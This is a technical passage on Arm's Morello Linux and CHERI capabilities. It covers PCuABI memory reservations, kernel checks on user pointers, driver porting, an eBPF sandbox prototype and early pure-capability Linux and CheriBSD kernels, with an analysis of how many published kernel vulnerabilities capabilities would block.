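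Reservations also explain why PCuABI rejects the `mmap` flag `MAP_GROWSDOWN` with the error EOPNOTSUPP (operation not supported). The flag creates a region that extends downwards, like a stack, whenever the program touches the page below it. Such a region has no fixed lower bound, so the kernel could not choose bounds for its capability or its reservation. The program's main stack can still grow because the kernel reserved its full range at the start.

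### Mapping 64 KiB and unmapping the middle

Suppose a program runs this code on a machine with 4 KiB pages:

```c
char *p = mmap(NULL, 0x10000, PROT_READ | PROT_WRITE,
               MAP_PRIVATE | MAP_ANONYMOUS, -1, 0);
munmap(p + 0x4000, 0x8000);
```

If the kernel places the mapping at 0x40000000, it records a reservation from there up to 0x40010000 and returns `p` with the same bounds. If the program then unmaps the middle 32 KiB, from 0x40004000 up to 0x4000C000, the kernel accepts the request because `p + 0x4000` has the same bounds and VMem permission as `p`. The 16 KiB on each side remains mapped and still belongs to the original reservation.

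The program can now try to map something new in the gap. To demand a particular address, it has to pass the flag `MAP_FIXED`, which tells `mmap` to use exactly that address and replace whatever is there. Under the rules that Brodsky and Kachhap implemented in April 2024, the result depends on the pointer:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 32 KiB at `p + 0x4000` | ENOMEM | The capability owns the range, but its pages are no longer mapped |
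| 32 KiB through a capability narrowed to the gap, with VMem | ENOMEM | The narrower bounds are still inside the reservation, and the pages are still unmapped |
| 32 KiB through the same narrowed capability without VMem | EINVAL | The capability does not own the range |
| 4 KiB through a capability for 256 bytes in the gap | EINVAL | The bounds do not cover the whole page |
| 32 KiB at the plain address 0x40004000 | ERESERVATION | The address belongs to an existing reservation |
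| 16 KiB at `p` | Success, returns `p` | The program owns these pages and they are still mapped |

ENOMEM is Linux's usual error for a lack of memory or a gap in a mapping, and PCuABI adds ERESERVATION, error number 192. If the program requests 32 KiB without specifying an address, the request succeeds, but the kernel places the memory outside the reservation. A load from `p + 0x5000` still passes the capability check but then faults because there is no memory at that address.

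Kachhap's October 2023 draft required a capability's bounds to match those of a reservation exactly, but the April 2024 version requires only that they lie inside one. A program can therefore give a component control over a few pages of a larger mapping by narrowing the capability's bounds and keeping its VMem permission.

The April 2024 code appears to miss one case. It treats a range as fully mapped if the mappings in it join up and reach its end, without checking that the first one begins at or before the start of the range. A request for 32 KiB at `p + 0x8000` would begin halfway through the gap and end in the upper mapped piece, so it would apparently succeed and reuse half of the gap.

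Reservations also give no protection once the program unmaps everything in them. Arm's kernel stores a reservation's details in its records of the mappings inside, so the reservation disappears with the last mapping. The kernel can then give 0x40000000 to a new request while `p` still has its tag and bounds, and a load through `p` would reach the new memory. If the new reservation covered all 64 KiB, the kernel would even accept `p` as its owner. To prevent this, the system would have to revoke old capabilities before reusing the addresses.

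### Unmapping, protecting and moving memory

Every call that changes a mapping starts with similar checks. The pointer must be tagged and unsealed, carry the VMem permission and cover all the pages involved, or the call returns EINVAL. Its bounds must also lie inside an existing reservation, or the call returns ERESERVATION. A program that unmaps the same region twice can therefore get an error the second time, where ordinary Linux would report success.

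`munmap` needs nothing more, but `mprotect` also requires the capability to have read, write or execute permission for each kind of access the program wants to enable. For example, a component with a read-only owning capability cannot make its pages writable, even if other code has a writable pointer to them. `mprotect` never changes the capability.

`mremap`, which resizes or moves a mapping, returns the program's own pointer if the mapping stays at the same address. If the mapping moves, the kernel creates a reservation at the new addresses and returns a capability for it with no more permissions than the old pointer had. The program must then use the new pointer, because it cannot adjust the old one to reach the new location.

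A program can also choose the destination by passing a second owning capability. The kernel refuses the move if the destination capability has any permission that the source lacks. Without this check, code with only a read-only capability to some pages could move them to an area for which it had a writable capability, and then change them.

The kernel applies the same ownership checks to `madvise` (which gives hints about memory use), `mlock` (which keeps pages in memory) and `msync` (which writes mapped files back to disk). It also checks `shmat` and `shmdt`, older calls for attaching and detaching shared memory. `mincore` only reports which pages are in memory, so its check is less strict. It accepts a pointer without VMem, such as one from `malloc`, as long as the pointer has some access permission and covers at least one byte of the first and last pages.

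Under PCuABI, programs can still pass `mmap` a plain address as a hint. If that address falls inside an existing reservation, Arm's code returns `ERESERVATION`, whereas ordinary Linux would choose another address. The code also rejects an owning capability passed without `MAP_FIXED`, because a program has no reason to prove that it owns memory it does not intend to replace.

### Signals, threads and larger structures

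When Linux delivers a signal, it saves the program's registers, sets a return address for when the program's handler finishes, and calls the handler. In PCuABI, that return address is a capability in the link register. If that capability had excessive bounds or permissions, a program could gain authority by sending itself a signal. Brodsky's patches of April 2024 restricted this capability and the one that identifies a queue in Linux's older asynchronous I/O interface.

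To start a thread, a program can call `clone3` with a structure called `clone_args`. Two of its fields give the new thread's stack and its thread-local storage, the area for variables of which each thread has its own copy. The thread uses both as pointers, so the structure must carry full capabilities with their tags. Pointer fields grow from 8 bytes to 16 and must start at a multiple of 16, which moves most of the other fields:

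| Field | Offset in ordinary 64-bit Linux | Offset in PCuABI |
|---|---|---|
| `flags` | 0 | 0 |
| `pidfd` (pointer) | 8 | 16 |
| `child_tid` (pointer) | 16 | 32 |
| `parent_tid` (pointer) | 24 | 48 |
| `exit_signal` | 32 | 64 |
| `stack` (pointer) | 40 | 80 |
| `stack_size` | 48 | 96 |
| `tls` (pointer) | 56 | 112 |
| `set_tid` (pointer) | 64 | 128 |
| `set_tid_size` | 72 | 144 |
| `cgroup` | 80 | 152 |
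| Total size | 88 | 160 |

The larger structure has three unused 8-byte gaps, after `flags`, `exit_signal` and `stack_size`. In an October 2022 exchange with Arm, Linux developer Arnd Bergmann warned that such gaps can leak old data from kernel memory if the kernel fills in only the named fields and then copies the whole structure to a program. `clone3` does not copy its structure back to the program, but other system calls do.

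Arm could have avoided the gaps by rearranging the fields. Vincenzo Frascino of Arm replied that developers would then have to maintain a different layout for each ABI, and that the change might break programs that depend on the existing order. Arm kept the order and planned to look for leaks with KMSAN, a tool that detects when the kernel uses or copies uninitialised memory.

The change in alignment can also make a structure's size differ between the kernel and a program. One such mismatch affected xtables, the part of Linux that stores firewall rules. Joshua Lant posted a one-line correction to the shared header and gave an `iptables` command for address translation as an example.

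### From the transitional ABI to release 1.8

When Frascino first wrote to Bergmann in September 2022, the full specification was still under review. Arm had chosen a more stable subset, the transitional ABI, and made sure it worked with the C libraries musl and glibc. The full specification was designed as an extension of this subset. Arm then released the first Morello Linux environment, which combined a PCuABI kernel with a port of musl and some basic examples.

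Programs for the transitional ABI already used capabilities for every pointer, but the kernel did little to limit them. The capabilities it provided for `mmap` results, the stack and the vDSO each covered the program's entire address space. An allocator could still narrow the pointers it gave out, so many ordinary overflows would fault. But any code that obtained one of the kernel's capabilities could reach everything in the process. Arm warned in its documentation that sandboxes were "straightforward to escape", for instance by making system calls.

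Bergmann considered the limited scope reasonable but had doubts about how Arm ran ordinary 64-bit programs. As Brodsky had suggested in 2020, a kernel with PCuABI ran them through COMPAT, the layer that Linux normally uses for 32-bit programs. Bergmann called this a "clever trick" but worried that it made an ABI with 128-bit pointers the native one almost by default, which could repeat mistakes from the first 64-bit ABIs. He suggested a separate layer for 64-bit programs. Frascino said that Arm had chosen COMPAT because it let Arm test pure-capability programs without first porting a shell, and that Arm might revisit the decision. Arm had no plans to submit the work to the official kernel in that form, because it had not committed to making Morello a product.

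Arm then added the missing restrictions over about 18 months. In January 2023, Brodsky still described PCuABI support as "mostly of a functional nature". In August 2023, Brodsky changed the kernel to derive all of a new program's stack capabilities from a single one. That capability was still unrestricted, but any restriction later placed on it would also apply to the others.

Kachhap's first draft of reservations kept them in a separate data structure. The October 2023 draft stored the details with each mapping instead. This required fewer kernel changes but could slow down calls that cover many mappings. With some unfinished patches added, this draft ran both pure-capability and ordinary versions of BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools. Brodsky posted the expanded version on 24 April 2024, with 25 patches by Kachhap and 11 of his own. After corrections to the tests and to musl, the expanded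 version passed Arm's own tests and its usual runs of the Linux Test Project and musl suites.

The next day, Brodsky removed the word "transitional" from the kernel's startup message and from the name of its configuration file, and wrote that the implementation was "pretty close" to the full specification.

The sources for release 1.8 list different changes. Brodsky's changelog for the kernel labelled 1.8.0 includes the checks on user memory and new structures for `bpf`, the system call for loading eBPF programs. It does not mention reservations. In slides on the release, Frascino (2024) says Arm had restricted most of the initial capabilities and implemented reservations. Frascino also promises more frequent kernel updates, so Arm may have delivered these changes after it labelled 1.8.0.

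### Known gaps and deviations

Brodsky's documentation from April 2024 lists several places where the kernel does not follow the specification:

- **Drivers.** Only some drivers compile with PCuABI enabled. In some of these, the structure for an `ioctl` command stores a pointer as a 64-bit integer, so the driver has to create a capability from the kernel's root capability for user memory. The bounds of the program's original pointer then no longer limit the access.
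- **Calls that affect other processes.** The kernel generally does not check capabilities in these calls. Examples are `process_madvise` and the calls that control which memory bank a process uses on large machines.
- **Startup data.** The specification puts the arguments, environment and auxiliary vector in a separate mapping. Arm's kernel still stores them on the stack, so the stack pointer also gives access to them.
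- **Very long arguments.** The kernel does not add padding for rounded bounds, so the capabilities for extremely long strings or argument lists may overlap.

Debugging is also limited. Core dumps, the files that record a crashed program's memory, omit the tags. Linux's `perf` profiler cannot record chains of function calls under PCuABI. Arm supported only one kernel configuration for the ABI and warned that enabling other options might cause errors.

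Brodsky removed two other items from the list of limitations because they resulted from design decisions that Arm did not expect to change. One concerns `ptrace`, the Linux interface for debuggers. Code in a process can create a child process that uses `ptrace` to read or change the parent's entire address space, whatever capabilities the code holds. A sandbox inside a process therefore has to block `ptrace` by other means.

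The protections of PCuABI apply only to pure-capability programs. Hybrid programs, which use the ordinary 64-bit ABI with some capabilities added, can still change any mapping in their address space through `mmap` and related calls. The kernel also does not check their buffers against the default data capability (DDC), so code confined by a narrow DDC can use `read` or `write` to reach memory outside it.

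The CHERI Alliance says the ABI in Morello Linux has reached "a good level of technical maturity". RISC-V still needs its own specification, which the Alliance says can build on Arm's definitions. Many of the rules, including those for reservations and owning capabilities, do not depend on the processor, but the register assignments and permissions such as BranchSealedPair and Executive are specific to Morello.

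## Arm's Morello kernel and what protects it, 2020–2024

Arm built PCuABI into a hybrid kernel, in which pointers to program memory became capabilities while the kernel's pointers to its own data stayed 64-bit addresses. Brodsky explains in the kernel documentation that replacing all the `long` integers in which Linux stores those addresses would have delayed a complete PCuABI too much. The kernel therefore respects the bounds on a program's pointers but has very little protection for its own memory.

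The CHERI Alliance compares this arrangement to running 64-bit programs on a 32-bit kernel, which is possible but not something a developer would choose. It considers the extra annotations and ABI translation a burden to write and maintain, and hopes that Linux will eventually do without hybrid kernels.

### Two sizes of pointer in one kernel

The build option `CONFIG_CHERI_PURECAP_UABI` turns on PCuABI. It redefines `__user` as `__capability`, as Brodsky had hoped in 2020, so most code that handles user pointers needs no edits.

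The old word order causes trouble only in complicated declarations. When a program passes a pointer to a list of pointers, for example, the compiler reports that the annotation is ambiguous, and a developer has to add a second version for PCuABI:

```c
void __user * __user *list;               /* ordinary kernel         */
void * __capability * __capability list;  /* kernel built for PCuABI */
```

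Brodsky writes that drivers rarely need this, because they mostly use simple pointers.

### From the system call to the copy

Suppose a program sends 64 bytes to a device with `write(fd, buf, 64)`, and `buf` is a capability for exactly those 64 bytes.

1. The program puts the file descriptor in register X0, the capability in C1 and the length in X2, then executes the system-call instruction.
2. The kernel saves the program's registers, including the tag on C1, and calls its own function for `write`. That function declares the buffer as `const char __user *`, so the compiler handles it as a capability.
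3. The kernel calls `access_ok()`, which checks only that the addresses belong to user memory, and passes the capability to the device's driver.
4. The driver calls `copy_from_user()`. This routine loads each piece of data through the program's capability and stores it in a kernel buffer through a plain address.

The processor checks the tag, the bounds and the read permission at every load in step 4. If the program had given the length as 4,096, the load at byte 64 would have raised an exception. The copying routine would have stopped and reported how many bytes it had not copied, and the driver would have returned EFAULT.

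The stores on the other side of the same copy get no such check, because they use integer addresses and are limited only by the kernel's default data capability (DDC). Zachary Leaf of Arm describes this kernel's DDC and program-counter capability as "completely unrestricted".

Drivers need no extra code on this path as long as the whole capability reaches the copying routine. If any function along the way keeps only the address, the processor has no bounds to check.

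### Memory reached through the kernel's own mappings

Some kernel code cannot use the copying routines. A disk or USB controller, for example, can write to memory without involving the processor, so its driver needs to know which physical pages hold a program's buffer. The driver calls `get_user_pages()` or `pin_user_pages()`, which take a 64-bit address. As Luca Vizzarro of Arm noted when adding checks to this code, the call discards the capability's bounds, permissions and tag, so the hardware does not check the access.

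Software has to do the job beforehand. A driver that is about to let a device fill a program's buffer would contain something like this:

```c
if (!check_user_ptr_write(buf, len))
        return -EFAULT;
n = pin_user_pages_fast(user_ptr_addr(buf), npages, FOLL_WRITE, pages);
```

`check_user_ptr_write()` returns true only if `buf` is a valid capability that allows the kernel to store `len` bytes starting at its current address. `check_user_ptr_read()` does the same check for reading, and `check_user_ptr_rw()` for both reading and writing. Brodsky made them test only for permission to load or store ordinary data, on the assumption that nothing copied through a kernel mapping contains capabilities. In a kernel built without PCuABI, all three always return true.

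The software check covers the full length of a direct memory access transfer before it starts, because the program's capability cannot limit the transfer after that. A 4,096-byte read into a 64-byte buffer therefore fails before the device writes anything. When the processor does the checking, the same read can fill the buffer before it fails. In the USB code, Vizzarro eventually placed the software checks only where a transfer uses direct memory access.

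The compiler does not warn a developer who forgets the check. Brodsky therefore lists patterns to look for when porting code:

- **A call to `get_user_pages()`, `pin_user_pages()` or a close relative.** These generally need a check first.
- **A cast from a user pointer to an integer.** The code is probably about to look up pages by address.
- **An explicit call to `access_ok()`.** The standard copying routines already make this call. A separate one means that the code uses either a lower-level copying routine, which is safe, or some other route to the memory, which needs a check.

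The check should require only the permissions the kernel needs. If the kernel only reads a buffer, a driver that checks for both read and write permission would wrongly reject a read-only pointer.

Brodsky exempts functions that access another process's memory, because a capability from one address space usually cannot authorise access to another. Mistakes in these functions can go unnoticed. The debugging interface, `ptrace`, has a command that writes one 8-byte word into another process. When Arm's developers widened its arguments to hold capabilities, they widened this value too, so the kernel wrote 16 bytes, overwriting 8 bytes of unrelated memory. Kristina Martsenko of Arm fixed this by changing one argument back to `unsigned long`.

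### Capabilities made from bare addresses

Sometimes the kernel has only an address and needs a capability. Arm provided several conversion functions, which differ in where the authority comes from:

| Function | Where the address comes from | What the result derives from |
|---|---|---|
| `make_user_ptr_for_*_uaccess()` | The kernel's own records | The root capability for user memory, narrowed to the access needed |
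| `uaddr_to_user_ptr()` | The program | The root capability for user memory |
| `compat_ptr()` | An ordinary 64-bit program | That program's DDC |
| `as_user_ptr()` | Any integer, such as an error code | The null capability, so the result cannot access memory |

The program loader uses the first of these functions when it clears the unused end of a program's last page of data. It has the address and length in its own records, so it can create a capability for little more than those bytes.

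`uaddr_to_user_ptr()` brings back the confused-deputy problem. The kernel applies its own authority to an address supplied by the program, so a program can have the kernel access memory for which the program holds no capability. Brodsky calls the function a stopgap for interfaces that cannot yet carry a real pointer.

Brodsky would not accept the stopgap for `userfaultfd`, which lets a program fill in its own missing pages. The interface takes arbitrary addresses from the program, and Brodsky was unsure whether PCuABI could ever support it safely, so Arm left it unsupported.

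### Porting a driver

Linux developer Arnd Bergmann expected `ioctl` commands to be the most tedious part of the port. Frascino agreed and said Arm had left them until last, porting only what it needed to work on PCuABI.

Consider an invented driver for a sensor. A program passes it a structure that gives a buffer for the measurements:

```c
struct sensor_read {             /* before */
        __u64 buf;               /* the buffer's address */
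        __u32 len;
        __u32 flags;
};

struct sensor_read {             /* after */
        __kernel_uintptr_t buf;  /* the whole capability */
        __u32 len;
        __u32 flags;
};
```

Many Linux interfaces store pointers in structures as `__u64` so that the layout is the same for 32-bit and 64-bit programs. A capability does not fit in a `__u64`. The type `__kernel_uintptr_t` holds a capability under PCuABI and remains a 64-bit integer in an ordinary 64-bit build, so the same structure definition works for both.

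For a pure-capability program, the structure grows from 16 bytes to 32, of which the last 8 are padding. Linux usually includes the structure's size in the command number, so the command number changes too. If the driver uses the letter `s` and the number 1, it changes from 0x40107301 to 0x40207301. Recompiling a program gives it the new number.

The code that handles the command needs three changes, shown here without error handling:

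```c
/* before */
long sensor_ioctl(struct file *f, unsigned int cmd, unsigned long arg)
    copy_from_user(&r, (void __user *)arg, sizeof(r));
    copy_to_user(u64_to_user_ptr(r.buf), samples, r.len);

/* after */
long sensor_ioctl(struct file *f, unsigned int cmd, user_uintptr_t arg)
    copy_from_user_with_ptr(&r, (void __user *)arg, sizeof(r));
    copy_to_user((void __user *)r.buf, samples, r.len);
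```

The last argument becomes a `user_uintptr_t` because it may be a pointer. Arm changed the argument's type in the kernel's table of driver functions, so every driver's `ioctl` handler has to match, even if none of its commands uses pointers. The driver then reads the structure with a routine that keeps tags, since an ordinary copy would leave `r.buf` invalid, and writes the measurements through the program's own capability.

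Under PCuABI, the old `u64_to_user_ptr()` returns a pointer derived from the null capability, so a driver that still uses it gets an error when it accesses memory through that pointer. Switching to `uaddr_to_user_ptr()` is a quick way to make the driver work again, and some drivers in Arm's kernel still used this shortcut in April 2024.

Bergmann proposed replacing much of this hand-written code with tables in which each driver would describe its commands. Common code would then copy the structures and convert them for each ABI, as Linux's video drivers already do. Frascino liked the idea, but Bergmann still had to raise it with other Linux developers.

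*Morello Linux Technical Update* (Frascino, 2024) reports that the kernel's graphics interface worked fully for ordinary 64-bit programs but only partly for pure-capability ones. Arm had got as far as `kmscube`, a small test program that draws a spinning cube.

### Running ordinary 64-bit programs

Arm called its support for ordinary programs compat64. It reuses COMPAT, the Linux layer for 32-bit programs, which Morello does not otherwise need because its processor cannot run 32-bit Arm code. When an ordinary program makes a system call, the compat code converts each pointer to a capability with `compat_ptr()`, and the rest of the kernel handles the call as it would for a pure-capability program.

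The pointer gets its authority from the program's DDC. In an ordinary program the DDC covers the whole address space, so the conversion restricts nothing. If a hybrid program narrows its DDC to confine some of its code, the capability should carry the narrower bounds. But Brodsky's documentation of April 2024 warns that the kernel does not check hybrid programs' buffers against the DDC. The warning may apply mainly to kernels built without PCuABI, where user pointers are still integers, so the copying routines receive no capability to check.

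Hybrid programs have another weakness. On Morello, a program can run untrusted code in the processor's Restricted state and keep the more privileged Executive state for itself. But the kernel always runs signal handlers in the Executive state, even if Restricted code registered them. Brodsky points out that Restricted code can therefore easily run code of its choice in the Executive state.

Drivers need a second `ioctl` handler to support compat64. Many drivers used the same function for native and compat calls, but the last argument now has a different type in each. If the argument is always a pointer, or never one, the driver can use a ready-made helper. If only some commands pass a pointer, the driver's author has to write a handler that calls `compat_ptr()` only for those commands. The sensor driver would also keep a compat version of its old 16-byte structure and convert `buf` before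 passing the request on.

The existing compat code rearranges structures, but it often also makes conversions that only 32-bit programs need, such as reading times as 32-bit numbers. A 64-bit program needs the rearrangement because its pointers are smaller than the kernel's, but it would get wrong values if the kernel also shortened its times to 32 bits. Brodsky advises separating the two and leaving the 32-bit conversions out of compat64.

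### io_uring and the `bpf` system call

`io_uring` needed more than new types because its requests and results can contain pointers but pass through queues in shared memory, which normally holds no tags.

Tudor Cretu of Arm gave `io_uring`'s structures capability fields and added compat versions of those structures. Cretu also let the queues hold tags by adding two flags to the kernel's records of memory mappings, one for loading capabilities and one for storing them. Only the kernel can set these flags, so a program cannot request tagged shared memory of its own.

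The larger fields also change the spacing of queue entries. An ordinary result entry takes 16 bytes, 8 of them for a value, often a pointer, that the program supplied with its request. An entry with room for a capability takes 32 bytes, so the kernel must determine which kind of program owns a queue before it can find the second entry.

The `bpf` system call takes a command number and a structure whose layout depends on the command. Leaf first converted only the command that loads a program, to settle the approach, and later extended the work to the rest of the system call. Linux rejects a `bpf` request if any byte after the command's last field is non-zero. That field ends at a different place in each ABI, so Leaf had to change the check too. Linux also passes each request to its security modules, such as SELinux. Leaf suggested changing the interface to those modules or changing when the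 kernel calls them, and asked other developers which was better.

### Tags, page merging and swap

Kernel code that treats a page as only 4,096 bytes can go wrong on CHERI. One example is kernel samepage merging (KSM), which searches for pages with identical contents, keeps one copy and shares it among the users until one of them writes to it. This saves memory on hosts that run many similar virtual machines.

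Suppose page A contains a valid capability. Page B contains the same 4,096 bytes, but a program copied them one byte at a time, so the tag is clear. KSM would treat the pages as identical. If it kept B, the owner of A would lose a working pointer and fault when it next used that pointer. If it kept A, the owner of B would gain a valid capability that it never derived from another one. In principle, a confined library could exploit this by filling a page with the bits of a capability it lacked and waiting for the kernel to merge that page with the one holding the real capability.

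In September 2023, Brodsky removed KSM from Arm's standard configuration. Users could still turn it on by hand, so Brodsky also made the page-comparison function always report a difference, which lets KSM run but prevents it from merging anything. Comparing tags as well as data would solve the problem properly, but nearly all private memory can hold tags, and Brodsky did not know whether merging would still be worth the extra work.

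Swapping carries a similar risk, because a disk does not store tags. Linux already has a partial model in its support for Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), an unrelated feature that attaches a 4-bit label to every 16 bytes of memory. Price and Marinas (2020) made the kernel save these labels in memory when it swaps out a page and restore them when the page returns. Shared memory needed separate handling because the kernel can bring a shared page back before any program maps it again.

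Saving the tags of a swapped-out 4 KiB page would take 32 bytes with CHERI, compared with 128 bytes with MTE. Restoring CHERI tags is more delicate, because each one turns ordinary data into a usable pointer. Arm's configuration file of April 2024 does not show whether Morello Linux can swap. It has no line that disables swapping, but such files leave out default settings, and the processor-specific code can disable swapping by itself.

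### Three bugs in one driver

Three mistakes in the invented sensor driver show where the hybrid kernel's protection stops. Assume that its author has ported it fully to PCuABI.

In one version, the handler ignores `len` and always copies 256 bytes of measurements to the program. If the program passes a capability for a 64-byte buffer, the processor stops the copy at the end of the buffer. On an ordinary kernel, the driver would overwrite the 192 bytes of the program's memory after the buffer. It would do the same on Arm's kernel if it had kept the `__u64` field and used `uaddr_to_user_ptr()`.

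In another version, the driver allocates 32 bytes of kernel memory for a label and copies `len` bytes into it from another kernel buffer. A program that sets `len` to 64 makes the driver write 32 bytes past the end of the label. If an object with a function pointer lies there, the attacker can choose where the kernel jumps when it next calls through that pointer. The driver uses plain addresses for both buffers, and the kernel's DDC allows access to everything, so the processor accepts every store.

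A third version frees its record of a session when the program closes the device, but a timer still holds a pointer to the record. The attacker gets the kernel to put a different object at that address and fills it with chosen values. When the timer goes off, the driver treats those values as a session. The timer's pointer is an integer without a tag, so revocation could not find it even if the kernel supported it.

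PCuABI therefore protects a program's memory from kernel mistakes made while serving it, but an attacker who targets the kernel's own memory has much the same opportunities as on ordinary Linux. An attacker who succeeds also defeats every program's protection, because the kernel holds the root capability for user memory.

### Confining eBPF programs

Leaf tried to use the hybrid kernel's remaining CHERI features to protect the kernel from eBPF programs, which users load into it for tasks such as filtering network packets or tracing system activity. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a *verifier* checks the program's possible execution paths and rejects it if it could access memory it should not. The kernel then usually compiles the program to machine code, which runs with the kernel's full privileges and no further checks.

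An error in the verifier can therefore give an attacker access to the whole kernel. Leaf lists 29 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2023 and says the list is incomplete. In one of them, CVE-2021-3490, the verifier miscalculated the range of 32-bit values after AND, OR and XOR operations. Frascino explains that attackers could use this to read and write outside a program's permitted memory. The major Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default. Leaf hoped that hardware confinement would make wider use safe again.

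The eBPF compiler already produces ordinary Arm code, so the kernel can confine that code by narrowing the DDC and the program-counter capability (PCC). Such compartments are usually impractical because most code constantly calls outside libraries, but eBPF programs can call only a limited set of kernel functions.

Morello's Restricted state has its own stack pointer and DDC, which the kernel can prepare in advance. In Leaf's patches, running an eBPF program takes these steps:

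1. The kernel saves its registers and prepares a narrowed DDC and a separate stack for the program. Compiled eBPF programs normally use the kernel's own stack.
2. It creates a sealed return capability that leads back to the kernel in the Executive state.
3. It jumps through a sealed capability for the program's code, which switches the processor to the Restricted state and narrows the PCC in the same step.
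4. Code at the start of the program clears the general-purpose registers, which could otherwise reveal kernel data.
5. When the program finishes, it jumps through the return capability. The processor switches back to the Executive state, and the kernel restores its registers.

Leaf tested this with an eBPF program that called `bpf_trace_printk`, a kernel function for printing messages. The function lay so far outside the program's code that the jump cleared the tag on the PCC, and the processor faulted before executing the function's first instruction. The kernel then killed the thread and printed an error report. It could not just stop the eBPF program and carry on, because the program might already have changed the kernel's data. An attack on the verifier would therefore cause a crash rather than give the attacker control.

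But eBPF programs are supposed to be able to call `bpf_trace_printk`, and the prototype had no way to let them call approved functions or each other. The limit on data was also loose, because Leaf set the DDC to cover the kernel's entire `vmalloc` region, where the kernel already places compiled eBPF programs. On 64-bit Arm, the kernel's own code and global variables appear to lie in that region too, so a program that got past the verifier might still have been able to change them. Leaf proposed setting aside a smaller area for eBPF, or giving each program its own compartment.

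Approved functions pose a harder problem because they have to run in the Executive state with the kernel's full access to memory. One of them, `bpf_strtol`, reads text from one address and writes the number it finds to another. If a confined program could choose both addresses, it could use the function to read and write anywhere in the kernel. System calls had the same weakness before CheriABI and PCuABI, but eBPF programs still pass plain addresses, which carry no bounds to limit the function's access. Leaf called filtering these arguments "currently unsolved".

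Leaf posted the prototype in April 2024 as 13 patches for discussion, three of them by Brodsky. Leaf had not yet determined its effect on speed. In slides from the same month, Frascino listed the eBPF sandbox among the kernel updates in release 1.8, but also described it as a request for comments and asked for help. Leaf thought the strongest and most straightforward design would use capabilities for every pointer in the kernel and eBPF programs, but would take a great deal of engineering work.

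## The first all-capability Linux kernels, 2022–2024

By the time Leaf posted the eBPF prototype in April 2024, two groups had built Linux kernels in which every pointer is a capability. Huawei and the German research organisation Fraunhofer released one in 2022 for RISC-V processors with a memory-management unit (MMU), the hardware that gives each process its own address space. Hesham Almatary of Capabilities Limited built another for embedded systems without an MMU. CheriBSD's pure-capability kernel predates both and offers a standard for judging them.

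### Where a kernel's bounds come from

In the invented sensor driver, a program could make the kernel copy 64 bytes into a 32-byte label and overwrite whatever came next. In a pure-capability kernel, the processor would stop the same copy at the 33rd byte, provided that the label's pointer covered only 32 bytes. The kernel starts with root capabilities for all of memory, so software has to do this narrowing for every pointer:

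| What the pointer refers to | What sets the bounds | What the bounds should cover |
|---|---|---|
| A global variable | Startup code, using a list that the compiler produces | The variable |
| A local variable | Instructions that the compiler adds to the function | The variable |
| A thread's kernel stack | The code that creates the thread | That stack |
| A small object from `kmalloc` | The object allocator | The object and any padding |
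| Whole pages | The page allocator | Those pages |
| A device's control registers | The function that maps them, such as `ioremap` | That device's registers |

The RISC-V kernel described in *Case Study* (Almatary, Mazzinghi and Watson, 2024) starts in hybrid mode because it does not yet have capabilities for its own variables. Startup code derives a capability for each global variable from the default data capability (DDC) and one for each function from the program-counter capability (PCC). It stores them in a *capability table*, from which compiled code later loads them. It also removes unneeded permissions from the DDC and the PCC. The kernel then jumps to its C code and runs in pure-capability mode from then on.

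The object allocator divides pages into small slots and returns a pointer to one slot at a time. It must keep a broader capability for the pages. When the sensor driver frees its label, it passes back a pointer that covers 32 bytes, and no instruction can widen that pointer. The allocator therefore uses its own capability to update its records and to create a pointer for the slot's next user.

Pointers to whole pages are harder to bound because kernel code often identifies a page by its physical address or page number and creates a pointer only when it needs one. That pointer has to be derived from an existing capability, usually the one for the *direct map*, a region of the kernel's address space that maps all physical memory. If the conversion does not narrow the capability's bounds, the caller receives a pointer that can reach all of that memory.

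CheriBSD still has this weakness in many places. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, found 401 uses of the conversion macro `PHYS_TO_DMAP`. CheriBSD's developers had switched 107 of them to a version that limits the pointer to one page. The others return a capability for the entire direct map, because the macro has no argument for the length the caller needs. Shaw (2025), in *Porting Linux to CHERI*, mentions a similar difficulty in Codasip's later Linux kernel, where some capabilities have to come from integer addresses.

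### CheriBSD's pure-capability kernel

Alfredo Mazzinghi, a researcher at Cambridge and Capabilities Limited, developed the first pure-capability version of the CheriBSD kernel, according to CHERI Alliance's *Alfredo Mazzinghi*. CheriBSD's *Kernel compilation modes* explains that this kernel protects components such as the network stack and the system-call layer from memory errors in their own code.

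Li and colleagues at the University of Utah used CheriBSD's public history to reconstruct the development of its pure-capability kernel. The main work seems to have taken about seven months, from late 2020 to mid-2021. By March 2025, the project had 267 commits labelled as pure-capability kernel work. Together with some related commits, they added 14,016 lines and deleted 2,834, almost all of them in the kernel. The seven-month figure understates the total effort, because CheriBSD's developers had been adding CHERI support to the kernel since 2013 and already had a working hybrid version.

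Most device drivers needed only small changes because they reach hardware through shared kernel functions, which the developers adapted to work with capabilities. Even OpenZFS, a large file system, needed only about 500 lines of changes. A typical fix changed the type of an integer field that held a pointer.

CheriBSD also narrows bounds to individual fields within kernel structures, the stricter option that CHERI compilers leave off by default. This option conflicts with a very common kernel idiom. Suppose the sensor driver keeps a timer inside each session record:

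```c
struct session {
        char              name[32];
        struct timer_list timer;
};

/* t points to the timer; find the record around it */
struct session *s = container_of(t, struct session, timer);
```

When the timer goes off, the kernel passes `t` to the driver, and `container_of` steps back from it to the start of the record. With ordinary object bounds, this works because `t` still covers the whole record. With field bounds, `t` covers only the timer, and the driver faults when it reads `s->name`. CheriBSD's developers annotated such cases so that the pointers keep the wider bounds, but an overflow through one of them can still reach the rest of the record.

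To estimate how many attacks such a kernel would stop, Li and colleagues classified 439 published vulnerabilities, 338 from Linux and 101 from FreeBSD. At least two people examined each one. For Linux, the results were:

| Type of flaw | Linux flaws | Blocked by bounds and tags | Blocked if the kernel also had revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
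| Use after free | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Other types | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 338 | 127 (38%) | 223 (66%) |

The totals for both systems together were 35% without revocation and 61% with it. The lower figure applied to CheriBSD's kernel, which did not revoke pointers to its own freed memory. The "other types" include missing permission checks, memory leaks and infinite loops, which do not involve a bad pointer.

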